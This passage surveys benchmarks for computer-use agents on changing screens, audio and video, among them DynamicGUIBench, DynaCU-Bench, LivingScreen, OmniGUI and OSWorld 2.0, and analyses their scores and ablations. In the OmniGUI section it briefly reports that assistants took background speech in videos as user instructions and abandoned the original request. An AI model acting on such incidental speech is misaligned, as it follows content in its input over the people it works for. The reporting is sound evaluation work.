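| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.1 | 25.8 |
| DynamicUI with Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.1 | 28.4 |

Liu, Pan and colleagues built the DynamicUI agent for DynamicGUIBench. The other agents were already weak on ordinary desktop tasks, so vanishing messages can't explain all of an 85% failure rate there. Every model does worse on DynamicGUIBench than on OSWorld, but the tasks differ, and some may simply be harder.

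The paper tested none of the leading models of late 2026. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% over five runs of a representative set of 50 OSWorld tasks. A model that strong would probably solve many of the memory tasks that Qwen3-VL-8B failed. But it still couldn't directly read a message that appeared in no screenshot, so its score on the 42 tasks about interruptions and content cues would be especially informative.

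The paper's comparison table is also unreliable on other benchmarks. It lists AndroidWorld as offline and OSWorld-G as online, which is the wrong way round.

### An agent that reviews the recording

DynamicUI records the screen from the start of the task, and before each action it looks back through the recording in three stages:

1. Frame selection groups similar frames, starting with three groups, and takes a representative frame from each. A model describes these frames and rates their relevance to the task. If none scores high enough, the software doubles the number of groups and tries again. It ends up with about three frames on average.
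2. Refinement compares the screens before and after each action and corrects the agent's record of what it did.
3. Reflection asks a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, to review progress and advise the agent on what to do next.

The paper's ablation, a test with some parts removed, gives these success rates:

| Added to Qwen3-VL-8B | Success rate (%) |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 15.1 |
| Frame selection | 17.4 |
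| Frame selection and refinement | 17.4 |
| Frame selection and reflection | 20.8 |
| All three | 22.1 |

Frame selection, which addresses missed events, added 2.3 points on its own, or between three and four tasks. Most of the remaining gain came with advice from GPT-5.4-mini. When Qwen3-VL-8B gave the advice itself, the system scored 11.3%, lower than Qwen3-VL-8B with no additions. DynamicUI's lead therefore depends heavily on another company's model. With 149 tasks, the two main scores (15.1% and 22.1%) each have a margin of error of about six points.

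The gains by category don't point clearly to better vision either. Compared with Qwen3-VL-8B alone, DynamicUI gained three tasks on interruptions, between six and seven on ephemeral references and two on changing lists. It lost one on content cues, where success fell from 19.2% to 15.4%. (The paper's text gives other figures for DynamicUI's categories, but they match the 20.8% version without refinement.)

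Liu, Pan and colleagues also tried taking extra frames at even intervals. One extra frame gave 16.8% and three gave 16.4%, and neither improved on the 25.0% that Qwen3-VL-8B already scored on interruptions. This may be because three evenly spaced frames from a three-minute recording are about a minute apart, so they have roughly a 3% chance of catching a two-second message.

Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that choosing informative frames matters more than adding frames. They compare these scores with DynamicUI's 22.1%, but that is the score for the complete system. If the evenly spaced frames came without advice from GPT-5.4-mini, the fair comparison is with frame selection alone, which scored 17.4% and completed only one more task than a single evenly spaced frame.

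### Seeing a message in time to act on it

Some messages have to be clicked before they disappear, so the agent needs time to respond as well as a screenshot. If it takes *L* seconds to turn a screenshot into a click, the chance of success is at most:

$$P(\text{clicked in time}) = \max\left(0, \min\left(1, \frac{d-L}{T}\right)\right)$$

With the OSWorld timings above (*L* of about 6.5 seconds and *T* of about nine), an agent would see an eight-second notification 89% of the time but could click it only about 17% of the time.

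Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested this directly by running the same task with and without time pressure. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B had to click a notification that lasted four seconds. It succeeded in all 100 trials when the screen waited for its answer. When the notification ran on its normal schedule, the agent still picked the right target each time but failed all 100 trials because it took 5.3 seconds to respond. Since only the timing changed, this comparison isolates the effect of a disappearing message better than the gap between DynamicGUIBench and OSWorld does.

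A faster harness can make a large difference with the same model. Chen and Wang compared Agent S3, a framework that makes several model calls per step, with their own controller, which avoids most of those calls. With an eight-second limit, their controller always succeeded and Agent S3 never did, but both failed with a one-second limit. The controller relies partly on updates written for these tasks, such as moving a pending click when its target moves, so it may not do as well on others.

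DynamicUI takes the opposite approach and makes extra model calls to describe frames, rate them and review the agent's progress. Chen and Wang point out that DynamicGUIBench doesn't score whether an action arrives in time, so it doesn't penalize these calls. In ordinary use, they would leave more time for the screen to change before the agent acts.

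## DynaCU-Bench: browser tasks that must be watched or heard

DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks from June 2026, covers both information that an agent could read on the screen with enough frames, like the messages in DynamicGUIBench, and information that may never appear there, as in a meeting or a phone call. Li and Shi describe these as tasks "that screenshot-only agents cannot solve" in *Agent-Computer Observation Interface (AOI) & DynaCU-Bench*, the code repository for their paper. This holds for some kinds of task but is too strong for the whole set, since one screenshot-only agent solved 38 of the 100.

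### Ten kinds of task

The benchmark has ten families of ten tasks each. Every family has three easy tasks, four medium ones and three hard ones.

| Family | Example | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | Identify the guest's name | Hearing |
| Meetings | Count the items in a chart that someone presents | Hearing, watching, timely response |
| Screencasts | Describe the work done in a terminal recording | Watching |
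| Carousels | Find a product name among rotating slides | Watching |
| Live dashboards | Read the current warning level | Watching |
| Vanishing notices | Click "Accept" on a cookie banner before it closes | Watching |
| Phone calls | Follow spoken instructions | Hearing, timely response |
| Interviews | Answer a series of spoken questions | Hearing, timely response |
| Shared documents | Resolve a conflict when someone else's edit arrives | Watching, timely response |
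| Games | Complete three rounds of a reaction-time game | Watching, timely response |

Each task is a single web page with its own scripts and synthetic speech, so the tasks don't become outdated when live websites change. For 93 tasks, a script checks the final state of the page, such as the text in a form field. Six more combine that check with a language model's rating, and one relies on the model's rating alone.

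The standard agent gets one screenshot per step and no sound. The harness waits two seconds after each action and ends the episode after 15 steps. Li and Shi also wrote 50 silent tasks on pages that never change, such as forms, tables and calculators, to check that extra observation doesn't make agents worse at ordinary tasks.

### A meeting with a spoken answer

In one meeting task, the agent has to enter the project's new launch date. A presenter introduces the team and then says, "We've moved the launch date to April 28th."

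The standard agent saw a slide without the date, chose to wait, and saw the same slide again. It ran out of steps after 15 waits and 51 seconds, and more screenshots would not have helped.

Another agent also received transcripts of the speech. The first covered only the introduction of the team, so this agent waited too. The second contained the date, which the agent typed into the form. That took two steps and 26 seconds.

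### How the observation layer works

The transcripts came from an observation layer that Li and Shi built to sit between the browser and the model. It works with any computer-use model that accepts images, without retraining. At each step:

1. The layer samples the screen about three times a second. When enough of the picture changes, it saves a frame, up to a maximum of five per step.
2. It monitors the volume. When there is sound, the speech recognition model Whisper transcribes about the last seven seconds. Roughly half of that overlaps with the previous stretch, so that words at the boundary don't get lost.
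3. The model receives the saved frames and the transcript with its next screenshot. As part of its reply, it writes a short note on what is new.
4. The harness later drops old images to save space but keeps the notes, which serve as the agent's memory.

On a silent, unchanging page, the layer adds no frames or transcripts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 61% of steps had neither.

The layer also gives the model a list of the page's interactive elements, taken from the DOM. The standard agent doesn't get this list, and it makes a large difference to the results.

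### Scores with and without the layer

The table gives success rates in percent on the 100 tasks. The middle column, available for six of the models, shows results with only the element list added, and no extra frames or sound.

| Model | Screenshots | Screenshots and element list | Full layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 57 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 46 | 69 |
| Grok-4.3 | 25 | – | 65 |
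| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22 | – | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 48 | 57 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18 | 34 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 29 | 45 |
| Fara-7B | 17 | 21 | 34 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | – | 25 |

Every model did better with the full layer, and chance could plausibly explain only Gemini 3 Flash's gain of nine points (p = 0.18).

The sizes of the gains are less certain, because nearly all the scores come from single runs. Claude ran three times with the full layer and scored 82%, 78% and 76%, so the headline figure is the highest of the three. GPT-5.4 scored 57% in the main comparison but 70% with the full layer in another test that ran it through a single backend. That 13-point difference is more than half of the 20-point gain in the table.

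With the layer, Claude needed an average of 4.8 steps per task instead of 10.7, which halved its estimated cost. Each task still took slightly longer, at 46 seconds instead of 41.

### What agents can do from screenshots alone

Five of the models have results for each family: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, EvoCUA-32B and Fara-7B. Together they made 50 attempts per family in each condition.

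| Family | Solved from screenshots (of 50) | Solved with full layer (of 50) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Podcasts | 0 | 31 |
| Phone calls | 3 | 33 |
| Meetings | 8 | 32 |
| Vanishing notices | 10 | 34 |
| Shared documents | 13 | 28 |
| Games | 15 | 9 |
| Carousels | 18 | 30 |
| Live dashboards | 19 | 32 |
| Screencasts | 20 | 34 |
| Interviews | 25 | 34 |

Screenshots aren't enough for the podcast tasks, and the same is nearly true of the phone calls. But agents without audio solved half of the interview tasks, so some of those pages probably show the questions as text or have answers that a model can guess. Claude solved eight of the ten dashboard tasks with or without the layer, because a dashboard often still shows the needed value when the next screenshot is taken.

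Agents can also catch brief events by luck, as the screenshot-timing calculation for DynamicGUIBench would predict. In one screencast task, the standard agent had to report the first command in a terminal recording. It missed the command at first but happened to capture it in a later screenshot.

In one supporting experiment, Li and Shi made 12 further tasks to check that the layer could cope with a different synthetic voice and with real terminal recordings. This experiment can't show how well the layer handles a new voice, because Claude solved 11 of the 12 tasks both with and without it. Without the layer, Claude solved all nine tasks with spoken content, which it could not hear. The material came from public sources such as Aesop's fables and Wikipedia, so Claude may have known some of the answers already.

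### Taking Claude's gain apart

Claude's 44-point gain has three parts:

$$38 \xrightarrow{\ \text{element list}\ } 57 \xrightarrow{\ \text{speech and notes}\ } 72 \xrightarrow{\ \text{extra frames}\ } 82$$

The 19 points from the element list have little to do with watching or listening. Li and Shi call this a prompt-format effect, but the list also helps with grounding. The layer also raised Claude's score on the static tasks, from 43 to 50 out of 50, with only seven extra frames in total and no sound. A fairer baseline for watching and listening is therefore 57%, which leaves a gain of 25 points. By the same reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain, the largest in the study, shrinks from 48 points to 23.

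The extra frames added ten points when Claude also had transcripts and wrote notes, but only about one point without them. Li and Shi also compared five ways of choosing frames: one per second, three per second, at random, those with many changed pixels, and those that an image-recognition model judged to be different in content. All five scored between 56% and 58%. But they ran this comparison without transcripts or notes, when the frames added so little that any difference between the methods would have been hard to detect.

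Software that captures a frame every second will catch most messages, however it selects the frames. The choice of frames may still matter in DynamicGUIBench, where evenly spaced frames could be a minute apart.

Adding the notes, which Li and Shi call "visual narration", to frames and transcripts raised Claude's score from 64% to 82%. All of that gain came from tasks with speech. Claude went from one to nine solved podcasts, from four to ten meetings and from four to nine phone calls, while the other seven families together lost one task. The podcasts and phone calls had hardly anything visual to describe, and the layer saved only three frames from them in total. Claude probably benefited from writing down what it had heard rather than what it had seen. In the meeting example, it noted that the new launch date had been announced in the audio.

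The evidence that keeping the notes as memory helps is weaker. Claude still scored 74% when the harness deleted each note right after Claude wrote it, compared with 82% when the harness kept them. Five of those eight points come from vanishing notices, where Li and Shi attribute the change to random variation. They also had a model review the ten tasks that Claude solved only when the harness kept its notes. An earlier note contained the fact Claude needed in only two of them.

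### Games and extra images

Games are the only family in which the layer lowered the combined score. Claude fell from five solved games to two, GPT-5.4 from five to three, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from two to one, while the two smaller models stayed the same. Each model played only ten games, but the cause of the drop is clear. Games keep running while the agent processes its observations, which took Claude about 2.5 seconds per step with the layer and 0.2 seconds without it.

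Slow models have the same trouble outside games. Grok-4 took 80 to 180 seconds per reply, and on harder tasks it ran out of time after one or two steps.

Extra images may also have hurt Gemini 3 Flash. It scored 57% with the element list, transcripts and notes, but 45% with the extra frames added. Li and Shi suspect that extra images make this model worse at choosing where to act, whatever the images contain. They tested this on 50 visual tasks, where Gemini solved 24 without extra frames, 18 with them and 17 when random noise replaced them. The pattern fits their explanation, but none of the differences is statistically significant.

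The breakdown by family gives further reason for doubt. Nine of the 12 points Gemini lost were in the four families with speech, where the layer saves few images (21 in 134 steps when Claude was the model). On dashboards and vanishing notices, Gemini's score fell from 11 of 20 tasks to two when it got the element list, before it received any extra frames. The list may therefore have caused part of the trouble, at least for this model.

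### A rerun by another group

Li and Shi designed the layer, wrote the tasks and ran the tests themselves, but they released the code and the result of every task. Su and colleagues used this release to test the layer on the 49 tasks that need no sound. They ran each task three times, without an element list. The success rate for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash was 39.5% with ordinary screenshots and 37.4% with the layer. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 34.7% with screenshots and 34.0% with the layer.

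So without sound and the element list, the layer brought no measurable benefit. Su and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, NightWatch, and used different models, so their result doesn't rule out the ten points that Claude gained from frames. But it suggests that other models won't necessarily gain as much. The layer also saved few frames on the tasks where they should matter most, averaging 0.19 per step on video tasks and 0.33 on tasks with vanishing notices.

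NightWatch, which interrupts the agent when the screen changes, scored 44.2% with MiMo, 4.7 points above the ordinary loop. That difference amounts to between two and three tasks. It also depends on the baseline. Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary loop in their own software, where it scored 33.3%, and measured against that version NightWatch's lead is 10.9 points.

Slow replies remained a problem even with NightWatch. MiMo failed 21 of the 49 tasks in every run, with or without NightWatch. It took an average of 9.1 seconds to generate each action on those tasks, and the notice, slide or game position had often changed by then. It ran out of time in 53 of the 63 NightWatch runs on these tasks.

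### Live voice models

Some commercial models accept continuous audio, so they might not need a separate transcription step. Li and Shi connected several of them to a browser and tested them on 12 tasks, three each from podcasts, meetings, phone calls and interviews.

| System | Solved (of 12) |
|---|---:|
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 0 |
| Grok Voice, which can't see the screen | 1 |
| OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 | 2 |
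| OpenAI Realtime with GPT-4o | 3 |
| gpt-realtime-2 with the element list | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full layer | 12 |

OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 recognized the speech almost perfectly. In one task it picked up the name "Dr. Sarah Chen" but could not click the right form field. With the element list, it solved nine more tasks and came within one task of Claude, which had the list from the start. Li and Shi conclude that a voice model can't replace their layer, but these results suggest that a good voice model may need only the element list. However, the test had only 12 tasks, and these models were built for conversation.

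The layer transcribes only speech, so it misses sound alerts, such as chimes or error beeps, which *OmniGUI* includes in its phone tasks. Synthetic voices are probably easier to transcribe than a real meeting, where people interrupt each other and microphones are poor.

### LivingScreen: choosing what to watch

DynaCU-Bench's observation layer selects which frames to save, but in *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the agent makes that choice. The paper's benchmark, LivingScreen, has 499 tasks in a browser copy of a short-video app, built from 1,528 mostly real Chinese videos. An average task has a feed of five or six videos, which keep playing while the agent thinks.

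At each step in LivingScreen, the agent can take a single screenshot or use a WATCH action to record the screen for a chosen time at a chosen frame rate. A WAIT action lets the video run without recording it. The agent can also click, swipe and type, and has a limit of 30 steps. It receives only what appears on the screen, not the page's code or the video files, so the benchmark doesn't test hearing.

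The tasks have three levels:

- Actions, such as liking a particular video or moving to a given time in it.
- Understanding, which involves multiple-choice questions that combine several videos and their comments.
- Applications, such as finding and reporting every video in a feed that breaks a rule.

Besides success, Yao and colleagues measure the watch ratio, the share of the feed's total running time that the agent records. If a feed has six 30-second videos and the agent records 18 seconds, the ratio is 10%. All figures in the table are percentages.

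| Agent | Overall | Actions | Understanding | Applications | Watch ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 94.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 94.1 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.3 | 90.4 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.2 | 87.7 | 64.2 | 46.8 | 11.6 |
| Seed 1.8 | 65.6 | 86.8 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 64.8 | 88.6 | 68.3 | 37.6 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6 | 64.0 | 45.1 | 27.7 | 8.5 |
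| GPT-5.5 | 29.8 | 50.9 | 38.4 | 0.0 | 14.4 |

The overall score weights the three levels equally, although the percentages imply that they contain about 114, 284 and 101 tasks. If every task counts equally, the top four models each complete 65% to 67%, so they are effectively tied. GPT-5.5 failed about half of the simple actions, so its low score reflects trouble operating the app as well as trouble watching. GPT-5.5 and Claude also received recordings as sets of images because they don't accept video.

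People succeeded more often than any model and watched less than the four strongest models did. They gave 52% of the videos a brief look, recording no more than a tenth of the running time, and then watched the relevant ones for longer. None of those four models gave more than 26% of videos such a brief look.

An annotator reviewed 100 attempts by each of those models. In 39% to 61% of the attempts, the agent watched too little of a video that mattered to the answer. In 25% to 43%, it watched too much of a video that was irrelevant or that it had already understood. Some attempts had both faults.

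Yao and colleagues instructed Seed 1.8 to glance at each video first and then watch only the relevant ones, as people do. The model watched too much in fewer attempts (36% instead of 43%), but its success rate fell from 65.6% to 59.4%. They infer that it lacks a skill that instructions can't supply. The evidence for that is weak because it comes from one model and one wording, and training the model to choose which videos to watch might still work.

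LivingScreen guards against the shortcuts that weaken some of DynaCU-Bench's tasks. Yao and colleagues tested the language model DeepSeek-V4 on the draft tasks, giving it only the videos' titles, hashtags and author descriptions. They removed the tasks it solved, about a quarter of the draft.

*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a web benchmark from November, also lets the agent choose which passages to hear or watch. Of its 300 tasks, 79 depend on audio or video, and a model that accepts these inputs can call a "listen" or "watch" action with a start and end time. The agent can therefore replay a passage it missed, which someone in a live meeting can't do.

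## OmniGUI: phone tasks with sound and video at every step

OmniGUI, released in May 2026 by researchers at the Chinese carmaker XPeng, tests whether phone agents can use video and sound to respond to what happens on the device while they work. Three benchmarks from 2024 test whether agents can learn how to do a task from a recording, such as a tutorial.

### Recordings to learn from

In *GUI-World*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) paired 12,379 videos of software in use with questions that a model answers without operating the software. They conclude that models struggle with changing screens unless people pick out the important frames. But this helped GPT-4o only slightly, raising its average score from 3.44 out of 5 with evenly spaced frames to 3.57.

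Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VideoGUI*, took 178 tasks from tutorials for programs such as Photoshop and Premiere Pro. When GPT-4o saw only the finished result, such as an edited photo, and had to work out how to make it, its plans scored 0.86 out of 5, compared with 2.68 when it had a written description instead. (The comparison table in *OmniGUI* lists more than 4,000 steps for this benchmark, but Lin and colleagues recorded 2,712 actions. The larger figure seems to apply the average length of the 86 long tasks to all 178.)

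*VideoWebArena* (Jang, Li and colleagues, 2024) has 2,021 web tasks based on 74 tutorial videos, which helped people but not models. On tasks from WebArena, people's success rose from 82.6% to 93.1% with a tutorial, while GPT-4o's fell from 14.9% to 9.9% when it received frames and a transcript. Later work suggests that the problem was giving the model the whole video. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cut tutorials into short demonstrations and let the agent consult at most one at each step, which raised success by 4.2 points on WebArena and 2.1 on OSWorld.

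### What the agent receives

For OmniGUI, ten experienced Android users thought up tasks and recorded themselves doing them on physical phones. The result is 709 episodes with 2,579 steps, an average of 3.6 steps each. They cover 15 Chinese apps, including WeChat and Bilibili, and 14 English-language ones, including YouTube and Spotify. (The *OmniGUI* project page now lists 708 episodes and 2,572 steps.)

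At each step, the model receives:

- a screenshot from just before the person acted
- a video of the screen since the person's previous action
- the phone's own sound over the same period
- the screenshot from two steps earlier, if there is one
- a list of the person's previous actions
- the written instruction, in Chinese or English to match the app

The model then chooses one of 13 actions. One of them is to wait, which many tasks require the agent to do until a particular moment.

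A tap counts as correct if it lands inside the target's box, and typed text has to match exactly. An episode counts as a success only if every step is correct. As in Android in the Wild, the model always gets the person's history instead of its own.

### How much each task depends on sound and video

The researchers sorted the episodes into three levels of dependence:

- Critical (211 episodes, 803 steps): for at least one step, the screenshot doesn't contain enough information to choose the right action. The agent may need to hear a ringtone, for instance.
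- Supportive (230 episodes, 860 steps): the screenshot is enough, but sound or video makes the choice clearer.
- Present (268 episodes, 916 steps): the screenshot and the list of past actions are enough, and the sound and video are just background.

To assign the labels, annotators first saw only the screenshot for each step and decided whether it made the right action clear. They then got the video and sound and judged whether these added anything essential. A second person labeled a random 100 episodes independently, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

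$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of episodes on which they agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. With groups of these sizes, *p*ₑ is about 0.34, so a kappa of 0.84 means they agreed on roughly 89 of the 100 episodes.

### Scores

The table gives the main results in percent. "Right type" means the model chose the right kind of action, such as a tap, whether or not it tapped the right place.

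| Model | Steps, right type | Steps, fully correct | Episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.0 | 63.6 | 33.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3 | 61.3 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.7 | 44.1 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.5 | 37.8 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 63.1 | 32.3 | 5.1 |
| VITA-1.5 | 39.3 | 12.1 | 1.1 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 32.8 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 17.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures from the table for some models, including 66.4% of steps for Gemini 3 Pro. The table is probably right, since the project page also gives 63.7%.

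Much of the difficulty is ordinary grounding. Qwen3-Omni chose the right type of action in 63.1% of steps but got only about half of those fully correct. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro had to turn on subtitles when it heard the commentator. It opened the video's toolbar at the right time but then tapped far from the subtitle icon.

The episodes also fall into five types according to the skill they demand. These are Gemini 3 Pro's results for each, in percent:

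| Type | What the agent has to do | Episodes in the type | Steps correct | Episodes correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Localization | Find a described place on the screen | 145 | 76.2 | 55.9 |
| Semantic understanding | Plan from the meaning of text, images or speech | 137 | 61.1 | 31.4 |
| Cross-modal discrimination | Combine what it sees, hears and reads | 141 | 59.1 | 30.1 |
| Temporal reasoning | Follow movement or the order of events | 156 | 61.0 | 22.7 |
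| Instant response | React to a brief sound or image | 130 | 62.7 | 27.6 |

Localization is clearly the easiest of the five types, and the step scores for the other four are within four points of each other. "Instant response" is a misleading name, because the screen doesn't change while the model is processing. A model that takes a minute to recognize an alarm gets the same credit as one that takes half a second.

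### Taking the sound and video away

The researchers reran three of the models without sound, without video and without either. For Gemini 3 Pro, the percentages of correct steps and episodes were:

| Input | Critical: steps | Critical: episodes | Supportive: steps | Supportive: episodes | Present: steps | Present: episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything | 57.9 | 33.2 | 65.2 | 34.4 | 69.0 | 33.0 |
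| No sound | 55.9 | 28.7 | 64.1 | 34.1 | 70.9 | 36.2 |
| No video | 50.0 | 16.0 | 59.2 | 25.2 | 67.7 | 35.1 |
| Neither | 48.9 | 17.2 | 59.0 | 26.3 | 68.9 | 37.8 |

On the critical tasks, Gemini's step score fell by 2.0 points without sound, 7.9 without video and 9.0 without either (10.5 according to the paper's text). These losses are small, given that the tasks supposedly can't be done from screenshots alone.

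The main reason is that an episode counts as critical if a single step needs the signal. The 211 critical episodes have 803 steps, so if each has one such step, these make up only 26% of the total. Suppose Gemini got 57.9% of them right with all its inputs and none without. Its step score would then fall by

$$0.26 \times 57.9 \approx 15 \text{ points}$$

even though it had become completely unable to do the part that matters. The episode score is a better guide, because one wrong step fails the whole episode. It fell by almost half, from 33.2% to 17.2%.

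But if the labels are right, the 17.2% is too high, because without sound or video Gemini should complete critical episodes only by guessing. Guessing may sometimes be easy. In one TED app task, the agent must tap "Share" when it hears laughter and "Like" when it hears applause, so an agent that knows when to tap has an even chance of choosing the right button.

The timing of the screenshots probably also helps screenshot-only agents. In another TED task, the agent has to pause the video as soon as the opening animation ends. OmniGUI's screenshot was taken just before the person tapped, so it may well show that the animation is over. An agent on a live phone, with a screenshot every few seconds, would not have one timed to that moment. OmniGUI may therefore understate how much a screenshot-only agent would miss in practice.

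The episode scores in the removal test fit groups of 244, 270 and 185 episodes, not the published 211, 230 and 268. The researchers may have changed some labels between the test and the final count, so the scores for each level may not apply exactly to the groups listed above.

### A tap due when the narrator pauses

One task in the video app Vimeo is to tap "Share" when the narrator pauses. The "Share" button may look the same throughout, so the sound determines when to tap it:

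1. The first clip is silent, because the narrator hasn't started. The right action is to wait, and Gemini 3 Pro waited.
2. In the second clip, the narrator is talking. Gemini correctly waited again.
3. In the third, the narrator pauses. The right action is to tap "Share", but Gemini waited.

Gemini got two of these three steps right, as would an agent that couldn't hear and always waited. In the TED task with laughter and applause, the first five of seven steps are waits, so always waiting would get at least 71% of the steps right. The paper doesn't give the total number of waiting steps, but they must reduce the effect of removing sound on step accuracy, since an agent can get them right without hearing anything. They don't raise the episode score, because missing the tap fails the episode.

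The researchers call this failure "auditory neglect", meaning that Gemini ignored the change in sound. The test's design may have contributed. Silence before the narration sounds the same as silence during a pause, and the model doesn't receive the sound from earlier steps. Its history lists only two waits. Unless the third clip includes the end of the narrator's sentence, Gemini would have had to infer the pause from something else, such as the video's progress bar.

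Transcribing speech, as Li and Shi did for browser agents, wouldn't necessarily solve this kind of task, because a transcript of words alone doesn't show how long a pause lasted.

### Sound and video that get in the way

Extra signals can also make agents perform worse. On tasks in the present group, where the screenshot was enough, Gemini 2.5 Flash's step score rose from 39.3% to 48.3% when the researchers removed both sound and video, and Qwen3-Omni's rose from 34.4% to 38.5%. Gemini 3 Pro's step score hardly changed, so this interference may affect stronger models less.

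The source of the interference seems to differ between models. Removing only the video raised Qwen3-Omni's score by 4.9 points, while removing only the sound raised it by 0.5. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) found the same pattern in this model outside phone tasks, on a test of misleading inputs, where its accuracy on the audio half rose by 14.4 points without video. Three other models showed the opposite pattern, scoring five or six points higher on the visual half without sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't fit either pattern, because removing only the sound raised its score by 2.4 points and removing only the video lowered it by 2.1.

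In *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of assistants that watch and listen, models tended to treat background speech in a video as new instructions from the user and stop following the original request. All four models tested did better on the affected task with the sound removed. An agent on a phone could make the same mistake whenever a video is playing. Speech may not be the only cause of the lower scores, though, since *When Silence Matters* (2025) found that even uninformative audio lowered models' accuracy on questions they could answer from text alone.

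Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Focused Omni-Modal GUI Agents*, used OmniGUI to study whether the most useful input changes from step to step. They withheld one input at a time from an older model, Qwen2.5-Omni, and measured whether the recorded action became more or less likely. The most useful input changed in 45.3% of pairs of adjacent steps, which is a reason not to rely on one input for a whole task.

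They also report that 90.1% of steps had at least one input that interfered, but this sounds worse than it is. An input counted as interfering if removing it made the right action more likely, apparently by any amount. If each of four inputs were equally likely to help or interfere, the share of steps with at least one interfering input would be

$$1 - 0.5^4 \approx 94\%$$

so random fluctuations could produce a figure this high.

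Their remedy, FocusGUI, is better evidence that models use these inputs poorly. This small add-on estimates how relevant each input is at the current step and steers the model accordingly, without removing any inputs. Across four open models, it raised the average share of fully correct steps from 11.2% to 33.5%. FocusGUI was trained on other OmniGUI episodes, so part of the gain may come from learning the apps and the answer format. But another add-on, which was trained on the same episodes and learned only where to look on the screen, brought much smaller gains. This suggests that familiarity with the data isn't the whole explanation.

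### Spoken instructions

The XPeng researchers also tested the models with a synthetic voice in place of the written instruction. On the critical tasks, where the model also had to attend to the phone's own sound or video, the share of steps in which Gemini 3 Pro chose the right type of action fell from 76.9% to 69.0%, and its episode score fell from 33.2% to 29.1%. On the supportive tasks, Gemini's share of fully correct steps fell from 65.2% to 59.9%, and Qwen3-Omni's fell from 33.5% to 27.2%. Neither model's episode score fell on the present tasks.

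The researchers conclude that models have trouble following a spoken instruction and other sounds at once. That is plausible, but the critical tasks also involve more video, and the test didn't vary the background sound separately.

Spoken instructions can lower an agent's success rate somewhat, even when the task has no other audio. For *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people record the instructions for 351 OSWorld tasks. An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 61.8% with written instructions and 58.9% when it received the recordings directly. Real voices are harder to understand than synthetic ones, and one misheard file name can make a desktop task fail.

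### Recorded sessions and older models

OmniGUI can't test whether an agent would notice a missed cue and recover. If Gemini misses the narrator's pause on a live phone, it has to wait for the next one or rewind the video. In OmniGUI, the next step begins as if the tap had happened. The researchers suggest a live version as future work.

The tested models are also getting old. The newest on the project page is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 65.4% of steps and 36.7% of episodes right, only slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers left out GPT-4o because its standard interface couldn't accept the mixture of sound and video, and they list no other models from OpenAI or any from Anthropic. The best desktop agents of late 2026 therefore have no published OmniGUI score.

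## OSWorld 2.0: long workflows, mid-task changes and recovery from mistakes

OmniGUI's phone tasks average fewer than four steps, and its agents never have to deal with their own mistakes. In June 2026, the group behind the first OSWorld released OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original tasks.

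### 108 long tasks

Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, such as clicks and typed commands, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld. The human times are rough estimates. For each task, two annotators each gave a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes or two to five hours, and the researchers combined the midpoints. OSWorld 2.0 reports no human success rate to compare with the 72% from the first benchmark.

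One task is to fill in a visa application, and another is to rebuild a bracket in the design program FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. Nearly two-thirds of the tasks need at least two programs or websites. About 90% of the workflows, which Yuan and colleagues call authentic, came from trained annotators who learned each field from tutorials, manuals and trying out the software. Only a few came from interviews with people who do such work.

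Live websites caused many of the faults in the first OSWorld, so the researchers built 31 websites of their own, including an email service called MailHub and a team chat called TeamChat. Most have invented names, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up in the real Gmail. Each site starts in a fixed state, and the evaluator can read its final state directly.

Some tasks require information that only the user has. The agent can ask a simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers only from facts the researchers gave it. In a check covering 20 tasks, people judged all its answers reasonable.

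The agents in the main tests worked from screenshots, with a limit of 500 steps and a three-second pause after each action.

### Scoring by checkpoints

When an attempt ends, the evaluator compares the final files and websites with a list of checkpoints, an average of 27.25 per task. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the agent met checkpoint *j* of task *i* and 0 if it didn't, and let *w*ᵢⱼ be that checkpoint's share of the task's score. For *N* tasks, the two main results are:

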